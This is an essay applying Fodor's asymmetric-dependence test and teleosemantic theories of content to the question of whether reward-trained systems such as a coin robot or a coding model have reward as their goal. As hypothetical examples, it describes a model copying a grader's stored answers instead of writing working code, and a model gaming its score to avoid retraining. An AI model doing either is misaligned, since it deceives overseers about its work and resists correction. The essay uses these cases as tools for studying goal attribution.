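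### From causes to objects of pursuit

L resembles a belief more than a goal, and a system can represent its reward without wanting it. One can apply Fodor's idea to goals by comparing what a system pursues instead of what causes a state. Many people go to work only because they get paid, and would take the pay without the work. Their pursuit of work depends on their pursuit of pay, but not the reverse, so of the two, pay is the goal.

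When applied to an outcome O and reward, the test consists of two questions. Would the system still pursue O if it believed that O brought no reward? And would it still pursue reward if it believed that it would get the reward without O?

| Pursues O without reward? | Pursues reward without O? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Reward is the goal and O is a means to it |
| Yes | No | O is the goal, and reward is at most a means to it or a sign of it |
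| Yes | Yes | O and reward are separate goals |
| No | No | The system wants only the two together, or something else that it expects from the combination |

To apply this to the robot, the engineer needs the variant with the register as an input, trained on enough different corridors to learn within a run which places pay. She freezes the weights and builds two side corridors. One contains a coin, but she has disconnected the switch, so touching the coin leaves the register at 0. The other contains a bare metal plate that writes a 1 when the robot rolls onto it. After the robot has visited both several times, she opens one corridor at a time and counts how often it goes in. (If she opened both together, a robot with two goals would show only which one was stronger.)

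If the robot stops going to the coin but keeps returning to the plate, its goal is the 1 in the register. If it keeps going to the coin and ignores the plate, its goal is the coin, and it used the register at most as evidence of coins. If it keeps going to both, it has two goals, perhaps because training attached it to coins and to 1s separately. If it ignores both, it may want only coins that set the register to 1, much as a collector may want a stamp only with its certificate. Or it may want to be recharged, if the engineer always recharged it after it touched a coin and the register showed a 1.

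For a language model that writes programs, O can be a working program, and reward can be a high score from the grader. The model must first believe that the grader checks only the layout of the answer, so a working program earns nothing extra. It must then believe that the grader compares the program's output with a stored list of answers, which the model could copy into a program that doesn't otherwise work.

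A model whose goal is the score will stop fixing bugs in the first case and copy the answers in the second, while one whose goal is working programs will fix the bugs and not copy the answers. A model that does both has both goals, and the stronger one prevails when they conflict. A model that neither fixes the bugs nor copies the answers may have approval as its goal and expect it only for a program that both works and scores well. Researchers have begun to run experiments of this general kind by training models to hold contrasting beliefs about their graders.

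Real behaviour will usually fall between these cases. Suppose the robot enters the coin corridor on 95% of runs when coins bring reward and on 85% when they don't. Suppose it also goes to the plate on 95% of runs when a coin lies there and on 20% when the plate is bare. Removing the reward then reduces its pursuit of coins by 10 percentage points, while removing the coin reduces its pursuit of reward by 75. The dependence isn't perfectly asymmetric, but the coin is a much better candidate for the goal than the reward is.

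### A frozen policy that does not represent reward

The original robot doesn't receive the register as an input. Once its weights are frozen, the engineer can cut the wire from the switch to the register and the robot will still roll up to the coin as before, because $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ hasn't changed. If she adds the metal plate, the robot will go past it unless it looks like a coin. The robot's behaviour therefore matches the second row of the table, since it pursues the coin even when there is no reward but doesn't pursue reward when the coin is absent.

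That result rules out reward but gives little support to the coin. The robot has no beliefs about reward for the engineer to change, so strictly speaking the two questions don't apply to it. Any policy that doesn't represent reward would behave the same way, including one that had only a habit of rolling right. If O were the right-hand end of the corridor, the test would favour that end over reward just as clearly. The engineer has to move the coin to compare it directly with the end of the corridor.

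The robot goes to the coin only because coins brought reward in training, and without that reward G might never have developed. But Fodor's third condition excludes this kind of historical dependence, just as it excludes the dependence of the dog's response to the bell on its earlier meals. To identify the robot's present goal, we need to know what its pursuit of the coin depends on now.

The two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse when training continues. Suppose the engineer cuts the wire but leaves the training algorithm running. Under the simplest update rule, a return of 0 changes nothing, so the robot keeps going to the coin. If the algorithm also uses a value estimate, each trip turns out worse than predicted, and the algorithm makes the next trip less likely until the robot eventually stops going. It then looks like a robot that wanted the reward all along, but it stopped because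 the algorithm changed the robot's policy, not because the robot revised a belief about what coins bring.

### Where the test breaks down

When a system pursues two things, the test can show which one depends on the other, but not whether either is a final goal. Someone who works only for pay may want the pay only to buy a piano. Similarly, a language model might want its programs to work in the long run and believe that low scores would lead its developers to retrain it. It would then copy the stored answers and neglect bugs that didn't affect its score. As long as it held that belief, its behaviour could match that of a model that wanted high scores for their own sake. An experimenter could tell the two apart only in a case where the model believed that its score had no effect on retraining.

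It is also difficult to change only one of a model's beliefs. If an experimenter tells a model that the grader checks only the layout, the model may infer that the user doesn't need a working program. It might then stop fixing bugs to help the user rather than to get a high score. The experimenter could instead say that the grader is broken, but that would suggest other things to the model. The result may therefore depend on which story the experimenter tells, which is a practical version of Boghossian's question about which worlds are closest.

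The test also assumes that the system has beliefs and that someone knows what they are about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding the concepts active in a system isn't enough to understand it. An AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, although both represent a war. He suggests that even a thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. But a thermostat has no beliefs about what reaching 70 degrees would lead to, so the test has no beliefs to change.

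Fodor wanted to explain content without assuming any, but the adapted test derives the content of a goal from the content of beliefs such as "coins bring reward". If the robot's belief could equally well be about the switch or the register, the result of the test is ambiguous in the same way. The robot's behaviour alone may not even show whether it believes that coins bring reward. If it keeps rolling up to the disconnected coin, it may want coins, or it may not have learned that they no longer bring reward.

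## Teleosemantics: content from selection history

Coins are special to the robot because of its history, which Fodor's theory ignores. Teleosemantics is a family of history-based theories on which a state's content depends on functions, either its own or those of the systems that produce and use it. Most versions trace these functions to past selection or learning. Functions are appealing because they allow for failure. For example, a blind eye still has the function of seeing. Similarly, a state misrepresents when it has the function of corresponding to some condition but fails to do so.

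### Selected effects

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The selected-effects theory explains this difference by the heart's history. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and breed, while the noise contributed nothing.

Larry Wright gave an early version in the 1970s. He proposed that Z is the function of X if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that Wright accepted. A man grips a live pole, and the current stops him from letting go. The current results from his grip, and the grip continues because of the current, but nobody would call conducting electricity the function of his grip. Karen Neander's 1991 definition therefore mentions natural selection explicitly. On her definition, a part's function is to do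 whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

On this definition, a part can have a function it can't perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A part also doesn't have to succeed often to have a function. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilizing an egg.

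Many teleosemanticists accept functions that come from learning within a single life as well as from evolution, so their theories could apply to a network trained on rewards. Ruth Millikan adds that new things can inherit functions from whatever produced them. For example, an octopus may form a skin pattern that no octopus has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus against that patch of seabed, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of hiding the octopus. A thought that nobody has had before could get its content in a similar way.

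### Dretske and the bacterium

Dretske's 1981 theory left no room for misinformation, so in "Misrepresentation" (1986) he added functions to it. Feser (2010) explains the idea with a doorbell. The bell is there to inform people that someone has pressed the button, so they take the ring to mean this even when a fault in the bell caused it. The bell gets its function from people, but Dretske thought that biological needs could supply functions without anyone's intentions. A state would then represent whatever it has the function of indicating, where indicating something means carrying the information that it is so.

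He applied this to the marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill it. The magnets' function could be to indicate any of at least three things, and two unusual situations distinguish these possibilities.

| What the magnets indicate | A bar magnet lures the bacterium upwards | Someone moves it to the southern hemisphere, where north is upwards |
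|---|---|---|
| Local magnetic north | No error | No error |
| The Earth's magnetic north | Error | No error |
| The way to less oxygen | Error | Error |

The bacterium's ancestors found water with less oxygen by following the Earth's magnetic field, which they did by following the local magnetic field, so selection for any one of these behaviors was also selection for the other two. Dretske concluded that the bacterium was not a clear case of misrepresentation.

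Dretske's remedy was again to require a creature that can keep learning new cues. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list of cues is complete. Dretske might have counted the cues that the creature could have learned, but Loewer was unsure that this would work. The requirement also awkwardly implies that innate perceptual states, presumably including the frog's fly signal, could never misrepresent anything.

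### Recruitment by learning, and Buckner's dilemma

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general condition for content, but he kept it for content that explains behaviour. Suppose a young bird has a neural state that happens to indicate flies. When the bird pecks while the state is active, it gets food, and the reward strengthens the connection between the state and pecking. Learning has then recruited the state to control pecking because the state indicated flies, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating flies.

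When the state later triggers a peck, it is what Dretske called the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the earlier relation between the state and flies, which explains why the state triggers a peck rather than a hop. The state's content therefore helps explain the behavior, since the bird is wired to peck as it does partly because of what the state indicated.

The dilemma Buckner raised about perfect and weaker correlations applies here too. In an invented example, the bird pecks at a hundred small dark moving specks while it is learning, and its state is active each time. Sixty of the specks are houseflies, twenty are other flies, ten are other edible insects and ten are bits of dirt.

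| Candidate content | Probability that it is there, given the state | Probability of food when the bird pecks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 0.6 | 1 |
| Fly | 0.8 | 1 |
| Prey | 0.9 | 1 |
| Small dark moving speck | 1 | 0.9 |

If indication requires a probability of 1, only the speck qualifies. The state was then right about the dirt, and it can go wrong only later, in an environment unlike the one in which the bird learned. Buckner finds this unrealistic, because animals go on learning throughout their lives. If a lower probability is enough, the state can be wrong about the dirt, but all four candidates qualify to some degree. Reward can't settle the matter either, because reinforcement learning responds only to how well things go together with reward, and all four do. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility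 of misrepresentation. (Buckner's own solution relies on the errors that an animal can detect and correct for itself.)

Prey stands out among the candidates in the example because it was there every time the bird got food and absent every time it pecked in vain. But anyone who chooses prey for that reason has switched from asking what the state indicated to asking what had to be there for the peck to succeed.

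### Millikan: what the user of a signal needs

Millikan's theory starts from that question. She holds that every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive, the first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. In a frog, the visual system produces the signal and the system that shoots out the tongue consumes it. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* explains how the consumer's function determines content. For the frog, the reasoning goes as follows.

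1. The tongue system has the function of supplying the frog with food, because that is the effect for which selection favoured it.
2. On some past occasions it performed this function, and those occasions explain why frogs still have it.
3. The least detailed explanation of its success on those occasions mentions that there was food where the tongue struck. Millikan calls this a Normal explanation, with a capital N because the conditions it mentions needn't be common.
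4. The signal's content is therefore that there is frog food at that place.

A frog that strikes at a pellet misrepresents it, however often frogs make this mistake. Papineau makes the same point about vervet monkeys, which have a special call for eagles. Even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up saves a monkey only when an eagle is there. The theory doesn't require a signal to correlate perfectly with what it represents, or to have ever gone through a period without error.

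It also seems to solve the distality problem, because prey feeds frogs and the light reflected from it doesn't. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's magnets represent the direction of less oxygen, since swimming where they point helped the bacterium's ancestors only if there was less oxygen there.

But a frog can catch only food that reflects light into its eye, so the light played a part in every past success too, as did gravity and the oxygen in the air. Millikan's defenders can exclude gravity and oxygen because they are present whether or not the signal is active. They can't exclude the light this way, because it comes and goes with the signal. They have to rely on the words "least detailed" instead, since a brief explanation of how the frog got fed can include the food and leave out how the frog detected it. The content of the frog's signal then depends on how much detail an explanation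 needs, which is not obviously a fact about the frog.

Other critics object that the content comes out too specific. A frog does not benefit from eating an infected fly, or from going after a healthy one when a crow is nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of producing such a signal only if what reached the eye carried information about infections and crows, which it does not. This reply makes content depend on the signal's producer as well as its consumer.

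Paul Pietroski's objection uses imaginary creatures called the kimu. A mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each dawn to look at the red sunrise. Selection favours the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that time. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in these kimu therefore means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski thinks it plainly means "red", because the kimu would run eagerly to a red flag among a crowd of snorf.

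Papineau answers that people who share this intuition imagine the kimu with a general visual system. If the state also helped the kimu find apples and avoid blood, its content would have to be a condition that ensured success in all these activities, which might well be "red". But if the state only ever gets the kimu away from danger, "snorf-free" is a natural reading. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the state's content depend on how many uses the state has, as well as on what selection favoured it for.

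### Neander: what the producer can respond to

Neander's informational theory implies the opposite about the kimu, because it bases content on the function of the system that produces the state. A visual system has the function of going into a certain state in response to certain causes, and the state represents those causes. Selection can favour a system only for sensitivities it has. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things but not to nutrition, so its signal means that there is something small, dark and moving. The kimu's state means "red" for the same reason.

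On this theory, the frog does not misperceive the pellet, but it can still misrepresent other things. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage, for example, snap at an experimenter's hand and even at their own limbs, neither of which is small, dark and moving in the relevant way. Neander also argued that her view fits vision science, in which a visual system must represent an object's visible features before it can represent anything deeper about it.

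Small dark things cause the frog's signal only through light, so Neander added a clause about means and ends. Suppose selection favoured a system for producing a state in response to both a distal and a proximal item. The state is about the distal item if the system responded to the proximal item as a means of responding to the distal one, and not the other way round. The frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the small dark thing, and not the reverse, so its signal is about the small dark thing.

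Applied to the bacterium, her conditions exclude oxygen, because oxygen doesn't turn the magnets. The means-end clause then favours the Earth's magnetic north over the local field. The bar magnet therefore causes an error, but a bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims to its death while representing north correctly. (Neander offered the theory for sensory systems, and one may doubt that a bacterium has one.)

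### Other ways to choose the distal link

Carolyn Price, among others, questions whether the means-end clause is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory. Peter Schulte defends its consistency but thinks that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. His own version of teleosemantics makes much of constancy mechanisms, which keep a perceptual state the same while the stimulus varies. The width of an object's image in the eye is

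$$w = f \, \frac{s}{d} ,$$

where $s$ is the object's size, $d$ its distance and $f$ a constant of the eye. An insect 8 mm long makes an image twice as wide at 20 cm as it does at 40 cm. If an animal combines the image with a cue to distance, it can go into the same state in both cases. No single image corresponds to that state, but a single size does.

Whether this is enough is controversial. The state still corresponds to a long list of pairs of an image width and a distance cue, which is the list problem that Dretske faced. A teleosemanticist has a better answer than a theorist who relies only on correlation. The pairs have nothing in common except that insects of the same size produce them, so an explanation of why selection favoured the mechanism would have to mention size.

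Price, whose own theory resembles Millikan's, instead proposes a set of principles meant to single out one correct function for each trait, and with it one link in the chain. Berent Enç agreed that teleosemantics needs determinate functions but raised problems for her attempt to supply them. Price also defends Millikan's verdict on the kimu by arguing that contents should make behaviour rational, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see a sunrise is also a good reason to climb a hill. And if the kimu want to avoid snorf, it is harder to explain why they dash to the red flag.

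### Shea: robust outcomes and several sources of function

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, broadens the kinds of history that can produce a function to include learning with feedback and the persistence of an individual organism, as well as natural selection. A behaviour can get a function from having helped to keep an animal alive, even if the animal has no offspring and learns nothing.

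Shea also requires that the system produce its outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition, while one that also closes them when the light changes just meets it. Finally, an inner state of the system must stand in a useful relation to the world, such as a correlation. In simple cases, the content is the condition whose correlation with the inner state directly explains how the system achieves its outcome.

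The frog catches prey at many positions and distances, so its feeding looks robust. The correlation between its signal and food directly explains its success, since the signal's correlation with dark specks helps only because many specks are food. Shea's theory therefore gives the signal roughly the same content as Millikan's does. The bacterium, as Dretske described it, has only one cue, like the plant that reacts only to temperature, so its magnets would seem to have no content. If it could also detect light, it might qualify as having content, which would be the direction of less oxygen.

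| Account | Frog's signal | Bacterium's magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, strict indication | Small dark moving thing | Undecided |
| Dretske, loose indication | Undecided | Undecided |
| Millikan | Frog food | The way to less oxygen |
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | The Earth's magnetic north |
| Shea | Food | No content, or the way to less oxygen if it has a second cue |

Some critics find even Shea's conditions too weak. Tyler Burge argues more generally that a theory should ascribe representations only where they help explain something, and that representations explain nothing about bacteria and plants that a causal account doesn't already explain.

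### Functional indeterminacy

The theories in the table agree about how frogs evolved but disagree about what the frog's detector represents. Fodor thought functions were too indeterminate to fix content. If every small dark moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, and every fly was small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. We can therefore describe the detector's function as finding either. But if content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

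The usual reply is that selection is causal, so the heart's function is pumping, not thumping, although the two always went together. Neander saw that this isn't enough, because several effects in a chain can all be causes of selection. She imagined antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where the pasture was better, so they were healthier and had more young. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for every one of these effects. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to dark specks, which helped the frog catch insects, which fed it and so helped it breed.

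A theory of content therefore needs a rule for choosing one step in the chain. Papineau's rule is to choose the effect that is specific to the part. The heart's specific function is pumping blood rather than circulating oxygen, because a failure to circulate oxygen may be due to the lungs. The frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, since other systems do the swallowing and digesting, so the signal means "flying insect". Papineau used to think the signal's content was indeterminate, but this argument changed his mind.

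It isn't clear that Papineau's rule picks out catching an insect, as he intends. Getting a small dark thing onto the tongue is an even more immediate effect. Neander, whose idea of specific functions Papineau adopted, concluded that the signal means "small, black thing". Papineau replies that a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt. But, as he points out himself, it also gains nothing from an insect that it catches and doesn't swallow.

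Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez argues that the content is the natural kind that explains why the visible features and the nutrition so often occur together, which is roughly "fly". Karl Bergman accepts that the content of the frog's signal is indeterminate and compares this to vagueness, which does little harm. He may be right about frogs, but the indeterminacy would matter more in a robot if the candidates were the coin and the reward register.

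### Swampman

If content depends on history, a creature without a history has no thoughts. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys him as he stands nearby. By pure coincidence, it also turns the tree into his exact physical duplicate. Swampman goes home, talks to Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. But nothing ever selected or trained him, so on standard teleosemantic theories he believes and wants nothing. (It matters that he is an accident. If an engineer copies the coin robot's weights into a second robot, that robot's states owe their structure to the first one's training.)

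Many people find it unbelievable that Swampman has no states with content, particularly if consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain. If it does, Swampman would see red just as Davidson did, and it would seem to him that something was red, which sounds like a state with content. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain. Neander and Papineau replied that a creature could be conscious without having any states that are about something.

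The intuition about Swampman may also be less robust than it looks. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out that even people who credit him with thoughts would hesitate if he appeared in a world that didn't match his abilities, with no oxygen in the air and chaotic light. Dretske compared Swampman to a replica of his car, a Toyota Tercel, assembled by a storm in a junkyard. The replica is exact, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we are inclined to call it broken. If that intuition is wrong, the one about Swampman may be too.

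Millikan and Neander argue that intuition is the wrong guide anyway. In 1700, people might have called any clear, drinkable liquid water, but they would have been wrong if it wasn't H₂O. Content may likewise have a hidden nature, in this case a history of selection. Papineau makes the weaker claim that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts would not refute it. Schulte objects that if content could exist without selection, the theory hasn't reduced content to selection.

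Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, also argues that present dispositions can't replace history in determining what a thought is about. Someone might say that Swampman is thinking of Davidson's wife because he is disposed to recognize her. His actual encounters can't settle this, since he may mistake her sister for her in the garden, and some of his thoughts, such as one about molybdenum, may never lead him to anything. So we have to consider possible encounters too. But he would fail to recognize her in a perfect disguise, and he would respond to her doubles as well if he visited the places where they live. He would also have trouble telling real rabbits from mechanical ones on a testing ground for mechanical rabbits.

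Millikan objects that counting only encounters under normal conditions requires specifying what those conditions are normal for. For an ordinary person, normal conditions are those in which their species evolved and in which they learned to tell one thing from another. Swampman belongs to no species and has learned nothing, so no conditions are normal for him in this sense. Boghossian raised a similar difficulty when he asked what makes one possible world closer than another, and Millikan answers that only history determines which situations count.

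Some theorists would rather drop the requirement that functions depend on history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart and brain have functions from the start. Critics have attacked this account heavily. Shea's theory is a compromise, because it also counts persistence and learning as sources of functions. Swampman has no functions when he first appears, but he begins to acquire them as his behaviour keeps him alive and he learns from its results.

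## What reward training selects for

A trained network has the kind of history that Swampman lacks. Its weights result from what it did in earlier runs and what reward followed. So if teleosemantics is right about frogs, the network's states can also have functions, and perhaps contents. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models is enough like evolution to satisfy teleosemantic theories, although they grant that it puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. The immediate pressure is only to continue a text plausibly, or in a way that people like.

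Some AI safety researchers have restated the theory in engineering terms, saying that a symbol means whatever some process optimized it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a town and the town isn't about the map. Mutual information is symmetric, but somebody altered the map to fit the town, not the other way around. The formulation suits records better than goals, such as a shopping list, because a goal isn't there to reflect anything. It is also ambiguous about training. The coin robot's training algorithm optimized the return, and G came to match coins because matching them raised the return. One can say that training optimized G to reflect coins, or that it optimized G for the sake of the register and the match with coins was a by-product.

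### Functions for parts and goals for whole systems

A heart has a function but no goals. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that training can likewise give a network functions without giving it goals, and that whether it also gets goals depends on the feedback.

Butlin's example of function without a goal is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 trained by supervised learning. AlexNet receives a picture and assigns probabilities to 1000 categories, and the learning algorithm compares the result with the correct label and adjusts the weights. After enough training, a pattern of activations that accompanies pictures of pandas causes the output "panda", and it came to cause that output because it accompanied pandas. This is the recruitment by learning that Dretske described in the pecking bird, so on his theory AlexNet performs actions. Butlin finds that hard to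 accept, because AlexNet's answer to one picture has no influence on which picture comes next, and the algorithm assesses each answer without regard to what follows.

He contrasts it with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games as well as people do. Each move changes the next screen, and a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a place where there are points. DQN therefore keeps a value estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and after each move it shifts the estimate towards removing the error

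$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) ,$$

where $s'$ is the new situation and $a'$ the best action there. Suppose all estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each shift covers half of the error. A move that scores a point and ends the game has an error of 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. The next time the system makes the move that leads up to it, no point follows at once, but the error is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the estimate for the earlier move rises to about 0.23. Credit for the point has passed back one step.

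Butlin concludes that a system has goals, and is an agent, only if it learned its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must respond to the way outputs change later inputs, and must tend to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. It need not keep a record of which situation follows which. It is enough that the total later reward affects how the algorithm adjusts each action, so the coin robot qualifies. A program that only learns which slot machine pays best does not, because playing a machine leaves the situation as it was. (The network that Wang and colleagues trained on slot machines is a harder case, since each play changed what the network received next.)

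On this view, a robot with frozen weights is still an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning, but a robot trained to mimic it is not. Suppose an engineer records what the coin robot does for every camera image and trains a second network by supervised learning to give the same outputs. The second robot rolls to the coin exactly as the first does, but its training matched each output to a single image and was insensitive to where the outputs led. Butlin accepts that two systems with the same dispositions can differ in whether they have goals. A follower of Millikan might reply that the mimic inherits its functions from the robot it copies. On either view, if the copy is exact, an engineer should predict the same behavior from both robots in a new corridor.

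On Butlin's account, the coin robot's goal is greater reward over an episode. Butlin treats goals as standards for judging a whole system. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act from a goal instead of a habit. The robot would be subject to the standard of greater reward even if G were only a habit of rolling right, so the standard doesn't establish that G is about the register or anything else.

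### One update on the robot

The details of the training algorithm show what kind of selection G went through. Take the robot at the start of a run, with a coin in view and two options, rolling to the coin or staying put. Each option $a$ has a score $\ell_a$, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities $\pi(a)$ that depend only on the gap between them. For a choice as simple as this one, the general update formula reduces to

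$$\Delta \ell_a = \alpha R\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[a] - \pi(a)\bigr) ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a]$ is 1 if the robot chose $a$ and 0 if it didn't. Say that the robot is untrained, so that each option has a probability of 0.5, and that the step size $\alpha$ is 1. If the robot rolls to the coin and the register shows a 1, the score for rolling rises by 0.5 and the score for staying falls by 0.5. That lifts the probability of rolling to 0.73. The outcome is different when the switch jams or a fault writes a 1 by itself.

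| What the robot did | Register | Probability of rolling to the coin next time |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the coin | 1 | 0.73 |
| Touched the coin, but the switch jammed | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stayed, and a fault wrote a 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Stayed | 0 | 0.50 |

The update depends on the camera image, the robot's choice, the probability of that choice, and the number in the register. Whether the robot touched the coin affects the update only through that number. As long as the register is always correct, favouring touched coins and favouring 1s describe the same updates. The two descriptions differ only when the register is wrong, and in those cases the weights change according to the register.

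Random errors leave little trace. If $p$ is the probability of rolling, and $r_{\text{roll}}$ and $r_{\text{stay}}$ are the chances of a 1 after rolling and after staying, the gap between the two scores grows on average by

$$2\alpha\, p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{roll}} - r_{\text{stay}}) .$$

With a perfect register, the last factor is 1. The factor falls to 0.85 if the switch jams on one touch in ten and a false 1 appears on one stay in twenty. Training then takes somewhat longer but produces the same robot.

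Systematic errors in the reward change what the robot learns. Suppose some training coins are aluminium and too light to close the switch, while some corridors contain steel washers that are heavy enough. The robot learns to pass by aluminium coins and roll up to washers. Or suppose the jolt of braking hard just short of a coin closes the switch. Since the discount factor favours early rewards, the robot tends to learn to brake short. In both cases, training selects for closing the switch, even if the engineer hoped it would select for touching coins.

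AlexNet has the same problem, although it receives no reward. If the people who labelled its pictures had mistaken red pandas for pandas, training would have adjusted the network to match their labels, and one could ask whether the function of its "panda" pattern is to detect pandas or to predict how people label pictures.

### Reward as the goal, or reward as fitness

One could argue that G is about the register. G's weights persist because rolling to coins led to 1s in the register. A part's function is the effect that explains why it persists, so G's function is to bring about 1s. If goals get their content from functions, then the robot's goal is reward.

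But every useful part of the network persists because it led to reward, including the weights that pick out edges in the camera image and those that steer the robot round a crate. By this argument they would all be about reward, just as every organ and signal in a frog would be about fitness, since frogs have them only because they helped earlier frogs leave descendants. Teleosemanticists don't say that about frogs. Fitness is the criterion by which selection kept the frog's signal, and the signal is about the flies, food or dark specks through which it met that criterion. Likewise, reward would be the criterion by which training kept G, and G would be about coins.

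The cases in which the register was wrong don't refute this reply, because evolution has similar cases. If most flies carried a fatal infection one season, frogs that ignored flies would leave more descendants, and evolution would select against catching flies just as training selected against aluminium coins. Nobody infers from this that the frog's signal was about descendants all along. The register's errors show what training selects for, which both sides can agree on.

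But reward, unlike fitness, occurs at a particular time and place. A frog can't see fitness or snap at it, because fitness is spread over a lifetime and makes sense only in comparison with other animals. A robot with a suitable camera could see a 1 in the register, and a robot with an arm could put it there. In this respect reward is like food, which frogs were selected for getting and can also pursue.

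The change to the weights may be a better counterpart of fitness than the number in the register. If a false 1 appears in the register but the algorithm misreads it as a 0, the robot's behaviour is not reinforced. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses "fitness" in roughly this way, and treats systems that seek reward as only one of several kinds of fitness-seeker, with no special standing. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a system's goals are about reward because training selects for it, since the same argument would also support the weight update as the goal, and then the survival of the weights.

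Teleosemantic rules for choosing which step in a chain a signal is about mostly pick something close to the coin, at least if G works like a frog's signal. On Papineau's rule, the network has done its specific job once the robot reaches the coin, since the rest depends on the switch. Neander's rule excludes the register for the original robot, because its network can't respond to the register. On Millikan's rule, the signal is about whatever had to be so for past runs to succeed. If success meant getting a 1, and the training included aluminium coins and washers, that is "something heavy enough to close the switch", which is neither the coin nor the register.

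### Is reward the optimization target?

Turner's essay has become the standard statement of the view that reward training usually doesn't produce a system whose goal is reward. Turner points out that reward is not an input to the policy, and also describes a robot that people reward for putting away rubbish. Each reward strengthens the computations that were active just before it, and these were about rubbish. The robot never pressed its own reward button during training, so no reward strengthened button-pressing. If the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it can foresee that pressing it would train it to care about presses and leave the rubbish on the floor. Since it wants the rubbish put away, it has a reason not to press the button.

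The last step assumes that the robot already has a goal about rubbish. A robot with a goal about reward would have just as much reason to protect it, so the argument depends on the claim that the strengthened computations were about the task and not the reward.

For some systems that claim is false by design. In a method called R-Max, which Butlin describes, the system keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward it expects in each situation. It then works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and starts on the one with the highest total. Such a system does select its actions for their predicted reward while it is running. Turner's argument is about policies like the coin robot's, which store no such table. (Even with R-Max, one can still ask whether an entry in the table represents the register or the touched coin that normally goes with it.)

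A more general reply starts from the register's errors. Suppose that nine corridors in ten contain a steel coin, and the tenth contains an aluminium coin at one end and a washer at the other. If the register records a 1 for the steel coin and the washer but not for the aluminium coin, a robot that aims at coins averages 0.9 per run, while one that aims at whatever produces a 1 can average 1. Any aim other than reward loses reward whenever the two lead to different actions, and training works against that loss.

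This doesn't yet require a representation of reward, because a network can do just as well by learning what steel coins and washers look like. But if every corridor had its own kind of fault, the network would need to learn either a long list of objects or the much shorter idea "whatever closes the switch". So the reply gets stronger as training becomes more varied, provided the network can form the shorter idea, which a language model that has read about graders can easily do.

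### Which traits spread

Whether such an idea would take over depends on how traits spread during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that an equation from evolutionary biology describes this exactly. A trait is anything one can score in a model's response to an input, such as whether it flatters the user. If $s$ is the trait's score, and $\omega$ is the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

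$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s] .$$

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, has two terms. The first is the covariance between having the trait and becoming more probable. The second covers changes in the score of a given response, and is zero for traits that one can read off the response itself.

In the first row of the robot's table, $\omega$ is about 1.46 for rolling and 0.54 for staying. Touching a coin has a covariance of 0.23 with $\omega$, which is the rise from 0.50 to 0.73. If the coin lies at the right-hand end, ending up on the right and producing a 1 have the same covariance. The equation measures how fast traits spread, but it doesn't identify which of them training selected for. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness from 1959 on, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears. The equation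 wouldn't show that he had selected for tameness rather than floppy ears.

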